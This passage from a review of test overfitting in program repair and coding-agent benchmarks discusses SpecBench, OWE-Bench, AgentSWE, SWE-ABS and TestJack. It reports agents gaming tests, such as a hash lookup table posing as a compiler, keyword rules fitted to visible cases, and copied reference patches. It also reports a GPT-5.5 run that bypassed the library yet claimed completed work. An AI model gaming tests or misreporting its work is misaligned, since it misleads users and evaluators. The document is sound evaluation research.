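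Their judgements of correctness are fairly well supported. For every plausible but incorrect patch they analysed, they supplied a test that it fails, and when they had to write a new test, they confirmed that the developers' own fix passes it. The denominator of 105 defects is more doubtful, because by their count 36 were deliberate changes in what the software should do, with no bug to repair.

The benchmark's maintainers accept part of the criticism. They write on the website for the *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* that some of the suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, and that libtiff's is particularly weak. They also point out that they used the original developers' tests, while Qi and colleagues based the stricter checks on their own view of what the programs should do. That is a fair point in general, but it seems a weak defense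 of tests for an image library that don't check the image.

### Kali, a tool that only removes code

Qi and colleagues read the plausible patches and found that 104 of GenProg's 110 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one early exit. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature and no other test used that feature, so disabling it made the whole suite pass. In libtiff, a check against oversized numbers contained a mistake. The patches deleted the whole check, which reopened a known security hole that an attacker could use to run code remotely. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

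Kali is designed only to remove functionality. It can force a condition to be always true or always false, make a function return early, or delete a statement. It matched or beat the three older tools in the number of both plausible and correct patches. Its three correct patches were for bugs where removing code was the right fix.

This makes Kali a useful baseline. If a tool that cannot write new code passes the suite as often as one that can, then passing the suite is no evidence that the second tool has fixed the bug. Qi and colleagues found that Kali's patches often pointed to the lines that the developers later changed, though they don't recommend using it to repair software.

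Software that separates correct patches from merely plausible ones would reduce the harm, and researchers have built many such detectors. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on sets of patches like those that repair tools produce in normal use. They measured how many patches a developer would have to inspect before finding a correct one. Picking patches at random did better than the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. Developers also often have so few patches that they can read them all. In an earlier study with ten repair tools, the median was two distinct patches per tool and bug.

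### The 2025 repetition with language models

Ahmed and Shinnar (2025) returned to the question in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, using 449 tasks from TDD-Bench Verified, a set derived from SWE-bench. For each task, a system called Agentless wrote a patch and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue text. Both systems used the same language model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Ahmed and Shinnar call the generated test, which the repair process could see, "white-box" and the benchmark's hidden tests "black-box", the reverse of the labels in the main 2015 experiment.

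With Claude, 229 patches passed their generated test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Ahmed and Shinnar call this the overfitting rate, but Agentless had not yet tried to make its patches pass the e-Otter++ tests. The failures therefore show that some generated tests were too weak to reject wrong patches, rather than that code had been fitted to the tests.

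In the next step, the model could fit its patches to the tests. When a patch had failed its generated test, the model received the test, the error logs and debugging notes, and could revise the code or the test up to 15 times. With Claude, 22 of 220 such cases ended in a pass. Only 7 of those 22 patches also passed the hidden tests, and one of the 7 had already passed them before the revision. Two other tasks went from solved to unsolved, so the net gain was four tasks. The overall overfitting rate rose to 25.5% with Claude and 35.9% with GPT-4o.

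The original patches for the two lost tasks passed the hidden tests but failed the generated ones, probably because the generated tests were wrong, and the model then rewrote working code to satisfy them. Bad tests were common. With Claude, e-Otter++ produced a test that failed before the reference fix and passed after it for only 63% of tasks.

Some of the revised code was plainly written just to pass the test. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, a bug turned double quotation marks into single ones. The model chained three text replacements that did just enough to pass the generated test. In other cases, the code accessed a program's private methods to pass, which Ahmed and Shinnar consider a security risk.

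They tried to reduce this by showing the model less during revision:

| What the model saw | Claude: passed generated test | Claude: also passed hidden tests | GPT-4o: passed generated test | GPT-4o: also passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and the debugging notes | 22 | 7 | 22 | 9 |
| The notes only | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Neither | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

Hiding the test produced fewer wrong patches but also fewer correct ones. With GPT-4o, correct patches fell from nine to five, and the share of passing patches that were wrong rose. With Claude, that share fell from 68% to 57% when the model could not see the test, but this compares 15 patches with 8, too few to support a conclusion.

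A better visible test helped more. When Ahmed and Shinnar also revealed the benchmark's own tests for the reported bug and hid only its regression tests, just 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. Developers don't have such tests in advance, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what better visible tests can achieve than a remedy. The remaining hidden tests also checked only for damage to existing behaviour.

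The results agree with those of 2015 on several points. Code that passes the visible tests still often fails independent ones, and revising code until it passes worsens the problem. Coverage is again related to quality, though weakly. On average, the generated test ran 95% of the changed lines in patches that passed both checks and 90% in patches that failed the hidden tests. The problem persists with newer models. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), which tested Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5, reports that overfitting patches are frequent and can pass developer-written tests. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) reports a similar finding for agents on SWE-bench.

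Ahmed and Shinnar conclude that repair now helps on average, whereas Smith and colleagues found that it often left good programs worse. A net gain of four tasks in 449 is weak evidence that working to generated tests helps. The two studies also used different measures. Smith and colleagues reported the share of held-out tests passed, while a SWE-bench task is either solved or not. Still, language models have an advantage over GenProg because they can read the issue. GenProg had no description of the bug beyond its failing tests, so a patch that deleted the feature met its goal as well as a real fix did.

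## Experiments in which agents build whole programs to visible tests

GenProg and its successors changed a few lines in programs that mostly worked. An agent that writes a whole program from a specification can make many more mistakes, and a visible suite of the same size checks a smaller share of its code. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave agents this task and then ran tests that the agents had not seen. Scores usually fell on the unseen tests, in one case from 97% to zero. The researchers disagree about whether the drop means that agents game their tests.

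### How SpecBench works

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, has 30 tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and a visible test suite. The benchmark has 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 held-out tests in total.

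A visible test exercises one feature, while a held-out test usually combines several. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might need all of these in a single query, such as this one:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
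GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The query matches employees to their departments, counts the employees in each department, and keeps the departments with more than five. Zhao and colleagues stated in the specifications that users would combine features like this. Every task has a reference solution that passes both suites.

The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with several other models. Newer models have since replaced most of these. In each run, a search program called the agent repeatedly, ran the visible suite on each new version of the code, and selected the version the agent would work on next. The Linear strategy refines one program and submits the last version. Autoresearch also refines one program, but submits the version with the best visible score. AIDE grows a tree of versions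 and continues from the most promising one, judged by visible score. Under Autoresearch and AIDE, visible scores therefore determine which version is submitted, as well as guiding the work.

### Two programs that passed their visible tests

One task is to write a compiler for C, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. During one AIDE run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, Codex took another approach:

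1. It compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a standard C compiler already installed on the machine, ran them, and recorded their output.
2. It stored the output in a 2,900-line table. The key for each entry was a hash, a short code computed from the text of the test program.
3. It wrote a "compiler" that computes the hash of whatever program it receives, looks up the stored output, and produces instructions that print it.

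This version passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones, because its lookup table did not include the held-out programs. The agent wrote the table, but the search strategy, AIDE, selected it over a partly working compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

The database program failed in a less obvious way. The agent wrote separate code, or a handler, for each feature, and each handler passed the visible tests for its own feature. In a query like the one above, the JOIN handler combines the two tables. The GROUP BY handler then looks for the department name, but the query fails because the handlers have no way to share information about the columns that the join added. The program passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of its held-out tests. These percentages are coarse because the task has only 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, so each held-out test is worth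 about nine percentage points.

### Code size, model strength and longer searches

Nearly all the agents scored almost full marks on the visible tests, so the differences between them appeared only in the held-out scores. The gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap they report is 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The fit is loose, with code size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

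Their explanation is that the number of possible feature interactions grows much faster than the number of tests. A simpler reason may also be that the longest tasks have fewer tests per line of code. The shorter tasks average 53 visible tests for a reference solution of 5,100 lines, or roughly ten per thousand lines, while the longest average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or roughly one per thousand. A suite with fewer tests per line misses more faults whoever writes the code, so the trend may reflect the tests more than any change in how agents behave on long tasks.

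Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had a gap. Search strategy mattered less, and no strategy was best for every agent. Codex had its highest held-out scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three search strategies.

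Longer searches did not help reliably either. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier study by the same group, reprinted as an appendix, found a similar pattern over 100 steps of work on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible measure was how fast a kernel ran by itself, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained with that kernel in place. The share of tasks with an improvement on the visible measure exceeded the share with an improvement on the hidden one by 26 percentage points at step 10 and 58 at step 100.

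The study counted every visible improvement without a hidden one as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A faster kernel may not speed up training if training spends little of its time in that kernel. The researchers also tried having the model review its own work for signs of gaming whenever the visible score improved. On kernels, this cut the rate of apparent hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, made up of scheduling and packing problems, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

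Larger and more recent evidence suggests that visible scores can help in choosing between programs, despite AIDE's choice of a lookup table over a compiler. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, from speeding up database software to designing an aircraft, with eight attempts at each. They scored the finished work on the cases supplied to the agent and on hidden cases, using the same formula for both. On the 21 tasks that allowed this comparison, picking the attempt with the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. It helped on 20 of the 21 tasks.

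It worked least well on software, where it recovered a third of the possible gain. One in seven software attempts passed every check on the supplied cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues score continuous measures such as speed and cost as well as correctness, so their figures aren't directly comparable with SpecBench's pass rates.

### Adding visible tests

A visible test suite can miss interactions between features, so Zhao and colleagues added visible tests in two stages. They first added tests that combined features, then added more that were about as difficult as the held-out tests. They did not change the held-out suite.

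The database gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the agents could see tests that combined features. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled there to satisfy a larger set of tests that placed conflicting requirements on closely connected code. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed. They conclude that better tests help when the agent can already do the work but lacks feedback, and can make results worse when the work is too hard.

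A change in the gap between visible and held-out scores is also hard to interpret when the visible suite has changed. Harder tests can lower a program's visible score, which narrows the gap even if the program is no better. The held-out score would be a better guide to whether the new tests helped.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment in *AgentSWE*, asking coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers while keeping their layout. A builder normally gets a written requirement and two visible cases. A language model then grades the finished agent on held-out cases from 0 to 100. For two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible cases and had an agent build each version three times.

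| Mean held-out score | No visible cases | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into editable slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

The first two cases helped a great deal, and the next two did not. The apparent drop on the slide task may be chance, because each figure comes from only three builds and the scores with two cases varied widely. Some visible feedback is clearly better than none, since builders with no cases produced almost nothing that worked.

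### Whether a gap means that the agent gamed the tests

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because the specification already requires every combination in the held-out tests. But those tests are also harder to pass, since writing a GROUP BY handler is easier than designing a database in which every feature works with every other. An agent that tried its best and fell short would also show a gap.

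Several of Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that the agents seldom set out to game the tests. The researchers write that the database failure was not deliberate reward hacking. When they sorted the agents' programs by what had gone wrong, they found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which fits with inability being the main cause. This isn't decisive, because a model that can't write a compiler also has more to gain from passing the tests with a lookup table.

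The C compiler task also casts doubt on the claim that the held-out tests only combine features from the visible ones. Its 46 visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and control flow. Of its 299 held-out tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid C, such as a `break` statement outside any loop. Zhao and colleagues used the task to grade Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its makers had tested it against GCC's suite of more than 900 valid programs and had not used SpecBench. The compiler scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it compiled an invalid program instead of rejecting it.

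Zhao and colleagues also describe this as reward hacking, but it looks more like an ordinary gap in test coverage, since the suite used to develop the compiler contained no invalid programs. The held-out score is also probably inflated, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the GCC suite that had guided development.

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap in points | Main cause of the held-out failures |
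|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 | Stored answers |
| Database with separate handlers | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features that don't share information |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | No rejection of invalid code |
| Codex's real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 | Faults that both suites expose |

The compiler with the smallest gap in the table fails nearly half of its visible tests. Some other compilers in the AIDE runs did not work at all and had a gap of zero. Interpreting a gap therefore requires the two scores used to calculate it.

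The definition from Skalse and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues cite as their basis, requires the true reward to fall as the proxy rises, so a gap between the two is not enough. If the held-out score stands in for the true reward, the compiler run meets this definition, because replacing the real compiler with the lookup table raised the visible score by 44 points and lowered the held-out score by 43. Zhao and colleagues report no earlier version of the database that did worse on the visible tests and better on the held-out ones, so there is no sign that working towards the visible tests made the database worse.

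Cole and colleagues measured gaps and cheating separately, and used much newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. On average, agents scored 18 points higher on the supplied cases than on the hidden ones. Language models then reviewed all 2,912 runs for signs that the agent had pursued the score without doing the intended work, for example by altering the grading code or searching for hidden answers. People checked each finding by hand and confirmed an exploit attempt in 38 runs (1.3%). Most of these attempts gained nothing, and cheating was too rare to account for the 18-point gap. Other studies also find little cheating on clearly specified problems. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting gamed tests, reports hard-coded answers in at most 2.1% of such cases.

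Many cases fall between cheating and honest failure. In one of Cole and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python interpreter. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter, and measured its progress only on them. This is test overfitting, but the agent may not have recognised it. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to predict their own results, the models estimated a gap of only 5.5 points. A model that knew it had fitted its work to the supplied cases would presumably have estimated a larger gap.

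The size of the gap also depends on how the evaluator chooses the hidden cases. It averaged 10.6 points where Cole and colleagues drew the visible and hidden cases in the same way, and 23.8 where the hidden cases differed by design. Two tasks that required models to work on new machines or in new regions account for that difference. Without them, the second average falls to 9.0. SpecBench's held-out tests also differ by design from its visible ones, so part of its gap may reflect differences between the two suites. The reference solutions' perfect score shows that a program can pass both suites, but not that an honest attempt by a current agent would.

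Comparing agents on the same split avoids some of this difficulty. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points on OWE-Bench, about twice the median of the other 13 models. All the models faced the same hidden cases, so those cases can't explain why its gap was so much larger. In a task to rebuild machine parts from drawings, its best attempt reproduced the example parts exactly but got similar held-out parts badly wrong. It also had the highest rate of exploit attempts, 5.3%, though most of its attempts at tasks contained none.

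Wang and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Of 50 attempts to build a complete agent, 11 scored at least 90 on the visible cases, and those 11 averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. Only one of them had hard-coded its visible cases. Across all the attempts, the program failed a basic validity check in 58% of the held-out runs that were traced, usually because it crashed or ran out of time. Wang and colleagues think the main difficulty is turning a written requirement into a program that works beyond the examples, even though the requirement states what the held-out cases test.

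Fitting to the visible cases was more common when the task was to improve an existing agent's score. Wang and colleagues found it in 14 of 25 such runs. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added rules that matched the visible task types by keyword and supplied prepared instructions for each. The visible score rose by 59.4 points while the held-out score fell by 15.1. This result again fits Skalse and colleagues' definition, and it is stronger evidence of a damaging shortcut than a large gap between the two scores would be by itself.

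Sometimes most of the gap between training and held-out error comes from one component of the score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares five runs in which agents tried to reduce an error score on Quran recitation data, after being told that a held-out set existed. In four runs, the held-out error exceeded the training error by 0.036 to 0.079. In the fifth, the difference was 0.543, and 0.5 of that came from errors in deciding when to abstain. On the rest of the score, the fifth run did about as well as the others.

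EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking deliberately, using about 750 coding problems, each with a checker that a program can exploit and a more secure one. The researchers planned to use the difference between the two scores to measure how often a model had learned to cheat, but many of the apparent hacks turned out to be honest attempts with bugs that the weaker checker had missed.

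The gap between the visible and held-out scores is a useful measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, and nothing in these experiments undermines that use. Treating the gap as a measure of gaming requires further evidence, such as the stored answers in the lookup table or a held-out score that fell as the visible score rose.

### A full score that bypassed the library

An agent can also produce no gap and still fail to deliver what the task required. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes a small experiment at Microsoft in which this happened. Agents had to rebuild a table component for web pages, converting it from React to Angular, two frameworks for building web interfaces. They had the full React source code as their specification, and they had to deliver a library of reusable parts that other developers could put into their own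 pages.

Ma and colleagues tested the result with 222 tests in Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. One test clicks a column heading and checks that the arrow marking the sorted column moves there. The tests needed a web page that used the library, so they ran on a demonstration page. The agents with access to the tests normally built this page themselves.

Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, under three conditions. In the first, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but could not read the test code, and their instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they had the same access, but the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance. Each condition was run three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5,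 for a total of 18 runs.

They then audited four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the demonstration page used the library's code or had its own copy of the behaviour. Each row of the table covers 12 audited parts, four from each of three runs.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts where the page bypassed the library, of 12 |
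|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 |
| No access to the tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| Access, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Access, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 6 |
| Access, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| Access, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 10 |

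Access to the tests raised the scores to almost full marks in every run but one. In that run, which scored 161, GPT-5.5 looked up how to use the test command but never ran the suite. But when Ma and colleagues audited 48 parts in the runs with access, they found that the demonstration page bypassed the library in 20 of them. In 12 of these, the library had code for the behaviour that the page never called, and in the other eight, the library had no working code for it.

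The zeros in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because the agents without access supplied no page that the tests could use. Ma and colleagues wrote a page for each library and connected it themselves. One of Claude's libraries had no code for moving around the table with the arrow keys, yet the audit counted that part as not bypassed. The comparison shows that the agents built mostly real libraries when they had no tests to run, but not what kind of demonstration page they would have written.

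To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling a component and observing what changes. Vera-Pérez and colleagues had emptied methods in the same way to find weak tests in Java projects. The clearest example compares two runs that both scored 222 overall and passed all 29 tests of column resizing:

1. In each library, the researchers found the method that changes a column's width.
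2. They replaced its contents with code that does nothing, and left the rest of the program alone.
3. They ran the 29 resizing tests again on the agent's own demonstration page.

With Claude's library disabled, only 17 of the 29 tests passed. With GPT-5.5's library disabled, all 29 still passed, because the page had its own code for resizing columns. Disabling the library caused no test failures in any of the 12 parts where it had code that the page never called. In all three control cases where the page did use the library, disabling it made tests fail.

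Holding back some of the 222 tests would not have exposed this. The held-out tests would open the same demonstration page, which behaves correctly, so it would pass them too and the gap between visible and held-out scores would be close to zero. The code is in the wrong place, and no test of the page's behaviour can detect that. Evaluators would need another kind of check, such as a page of their own that uses only the library. That check can also go wrong. One of the pages that Ma and colleagues wrote for the runs without access supplied some navigation that the library lacked, which raised the score from 148 to 170 until they noticed and removed it.

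For the 12 unused parts, the ablation shows that the passing tests depended on other code, but not that the library's own code is faulty. A developer who installed one of these libraries might find that sorting works correctly. The eight missing parts are clear failures to deliver what the task asked for. In the most extreme run, GPT-5.5 wrote no library and put everything into one file of 1,758 lines, but its final message listed "standalone table primitives" among the completed work.

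Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking. They use the term mainly for an agent exploiting a flawed measure, and they argue that their tests were fair, since a correct library would pass all 222, the agents could not read the test code, and nobody had told them that passing was the goal. The eight missing parts would surely qualify under the broader definition, which covers scoring well in ways that miss what the measure was meant to capture. Zhao and colleagues use the term more broadly still, applying it to a database that failed without any deliberate gaming.

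Ma and colleagues leave open the question of the agents' motives. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it knew what it was leaving out, but the final messages describing a complete library suggest that it did not. The sample is very small, with one task, one commercial product and two models. Seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests had at least one bypassed part, two with Claude and five with GPT-5.5. Several instructions changed at once between the second and third conditions, so the extra cases in the third can't be attributed to the missing warning. Ma and colleagues claim only that the failure can occur, and say they don't know how often it does in other agents and other kinds of software.

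## Audits that find tests too weak to reject wrong code

The researchers in those experiments wrote a second suite in advance and held it back. An audit starts later, with programs that a benchmark or a contest has already accepted. The auditors build a stronger check, run it on those programs and count how many fail. In many cases the agents that wrote the programs never saw the original tests, because SWE-bench and similar benchmarks keep them hidden. An agent can't easily fit its code to tests it hasn't seen, so when a wrong patch passes them, it's more likely that the tests were too weak.

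### More inputs, with answers from other programs

The simplest way to strengthen a test suite is to run more inputs and take the expected outputs from a program known to be right. EvalPlus did this in 2023 for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021 with only a few tests each. A language model writes some starting inputs, software alters them according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), this gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. But the new inputs tend to stay close to the starting ones. A leap-year test that began at 2024 would need 76 one-year steps to reach 2100, which is divisible by 4 but isn't a leap year.

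Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, audited the official tests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site where experts write the tests. They took 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted on 106 problems and had five coding agents write up to 50 inputs per problem. The agents saw the problem statement and one correct solution, but neither the official tests nor the programs under audit. At least 906 of the accepted programs (4.4%) gave a wrong answer or crashed on an input that the problem allows. One program that looks for repeated stretches of text returned 0 for "aa" instead of 1, because it handled the first letter in a separate loop that never updated the longest repeat found so far.

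A single reference solution can be wrong, so Xie and colleagues used the majority answer of eight accepted solutions and settled disputes with slow programs that try every possibility. On one problem, the majority answer was still the outlier when they compared it with 200 accepted programs, and they withdrew 123 findings. One of the researchers then checked a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none, which suggests that fewer than 2% of the 906 findings are mistaken.

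The 4.4% comes from the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem and may not hold for the whole site. It also does not mean that the official tests are worse than the agents' tests, since the two miss different faults. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the logic bugs when rerun, the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs caught 82.7%.

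Other contests have the same weakness. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an automated judge that broke two programs accepted by the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One grouped cows, then ran a loop whose length grew with the square of the group's size. The judge put all 200,000 cows into one group, and the program exceeded the time limit.

### Targeted tests for repairs to real software

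A repair to a web framework has no single input to vary, so auditors must decide which behaviour to test. In 2024, reviewers for a project called SWE-Bench+ did this by hand. They read one agent's successful SWE-bench patches and excluded those that had passed only because of weak tests or because the solution had leaked. The agent's resolution rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, according to *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This removed about two thirds of the successes, but the share of patches that were wrong may be smaller, since a patch copied from a leaked solution may still work.

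UTBoost (2025) used a language model to write extra tests, which exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. Yu and colleagues, some of whom had built UTBoost, later ran its tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, the tests rejected 105, all from 10 tasks. The average score fell by only 0.7 points, but 24 of the 30 agents changed rank. The rank changes are weak evidence about the tests, because the scores were so close (four agents had tied at 71.2%) that almost any correction would have reordered them.

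SWE-ABS, the newer tool, looks for gaps more systematically:

1. A language model reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes further tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. An analysis of the code finds the lines that affect the patch or depend on it. The model adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
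3. The model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the gold patch that still pass the benchmark's tests. Language models vote on whether each mutant really behaves differently.
4. For each wrong mutant that the new tests also accept, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a correct mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

In one task from Astropy, the astronomy library, a file may mark a missing value with the word "NO" in any mix of capitals. A mutant recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the benchmark's tests used only the first two spellings.

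The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. After the first step, 190 tasks were affected. Tests for lines that had never run raised that number to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. This fits Voas's account of why faults stay hidden, in which running the faulty line is only the first condition for a failure.

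Yu and colleagues' main example is a task from the web framework Django. The agent had to change how Django starts the command-line client for the PostgreSQL database, so that the password travels in an environment variable. In outline, the two versions differ by one conversion:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd         # 25 accepted patches
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)    # gold patch
```

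An environment variable can hold only text. The benchmark's test used the password "secret", which is already text, so patches passed whether or not they converted the password to text. The new test uses a number as the password, and the 25 patches that don't convert it fail.

Two of the researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. In one of the logic errors, an agent had to make a Django button depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them, but its patch required both permissions.

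### Tests written after reading the patch

SWE-ABS finishes its tests before examining any agent's patch, so it can catch only mistakes similar to those its tests were designed to find. TestJack, which Yao and colleagues released in October 2026, examines each passing patch separately. An audit agent lists the task's requirements, notes which ones the benchmark doesn't test, and looks for code in the patch that no test runs. It then writes a test for each fault it suspects. A test counts against the patch only if it checks a requirement of the task, passes on the reference solution and fails on the patch. A second agent reviews the tests and discards any that check for something the task doesn't require.

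Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 passing attempts by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| **Total** | **4,487** | **1,545** | **34.4%** |

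DeepSWE accounts for four fifths of the refutations, and without it the overall share is 18.6%. Its high rate is surprising, because its authors wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. TestJack's 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is well below the 19.8% from SWE-ABS. TestJack audited a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the SWE-ABS patches came from agents submitted in 2025. The difference may reflect better patches, a stricter standard for refuting them, or both.

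Some of the faults were large. One SWE-bench Pro task was to make the music server Navidrome store album image paths in its database, which required a new column. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program but never created the column. The only graded test checked that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`, which doesn't need a database, so the patch passed. Navidrome's own database tests fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

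In a DeepSWE task, a test checked that a compressed snapshot was smaller than another snapshot but never tried to decompress it. If the compressed data wasn't smaller, one agent's code cut it to one byte less than the other snapshot's length, so it could no longer be decompressed. Yao and colleagues class this as reward hacking. They are more cautious about a patch to the Open Library website that always reported one failed deletion, however many records conflicted. The benchmark's test contained exactly one conflict, but the task description also contained the phrase "one failure", so the agent may have misread the description.

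### Tests that maintainers wrote for the real fix

Auditors can get stronger tests from developers, who often add tests when they fix a bug. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected such tests for 112 security bugs in 84 open-source projects. Security benchmarks often use a much weaker check. They run a "proof of concept", an input known to crash the program, and count the bug as fixed if the crash stops. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, one such benchmark, but warns that a patch may merely suppress the one crash tested.

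Le and colleagues tried three Claude models. With the newest, Claude Opus 4.7, 90.2% of the patches stopped the crash but only 60.7% passed the maintainers' tests, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the stronger check. The projects' older tests missed most of these failures, since 94.6% of the patches passed them.

For example, PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, crashed on `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty array. PHP identifies types internally by number, using 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. To decide whether both endpoints were strings, the code added their type numbers and checked whether the sum was at least 12. Two strings add up to 12, but so do a decimal number and an array, so the code treated the array as a string and crashed.

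The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch might instead raise an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But the defensive patch also rejects valid calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, in which PHP converts the string to a number. The maintainers' test includes that call and checks that it returns a particular list.

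Showing the agent the proof of concept, the code that triggers the crash, made the weaker check even less informative. On the 62 bugs in Go projects, Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash 69.4% of the time without seeing the proof of concept and 95.2% of the time after seeing it. The share passing the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, so the gap between the two checks grew from 27.5 points to 46.8. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 26-point rise in stopped crashes is probably too large to be chance.

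### Correct patches copied from the setup

A stronger suite can't expose a patch that is correct because the agent found the answer. In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Le and colleagues saw this happen in three ways:

- With web search switched on, an agent fetched the real fix within its first four actions and later cited the page.
- In a copy of a project that still had its full history, an agent looked up an earlier fix for a related bug and reproduced it almost line for line.
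- In an early version of the harness, an agent read a configuration file that named the location of the reference patch. Its own edits were identical to that patch.

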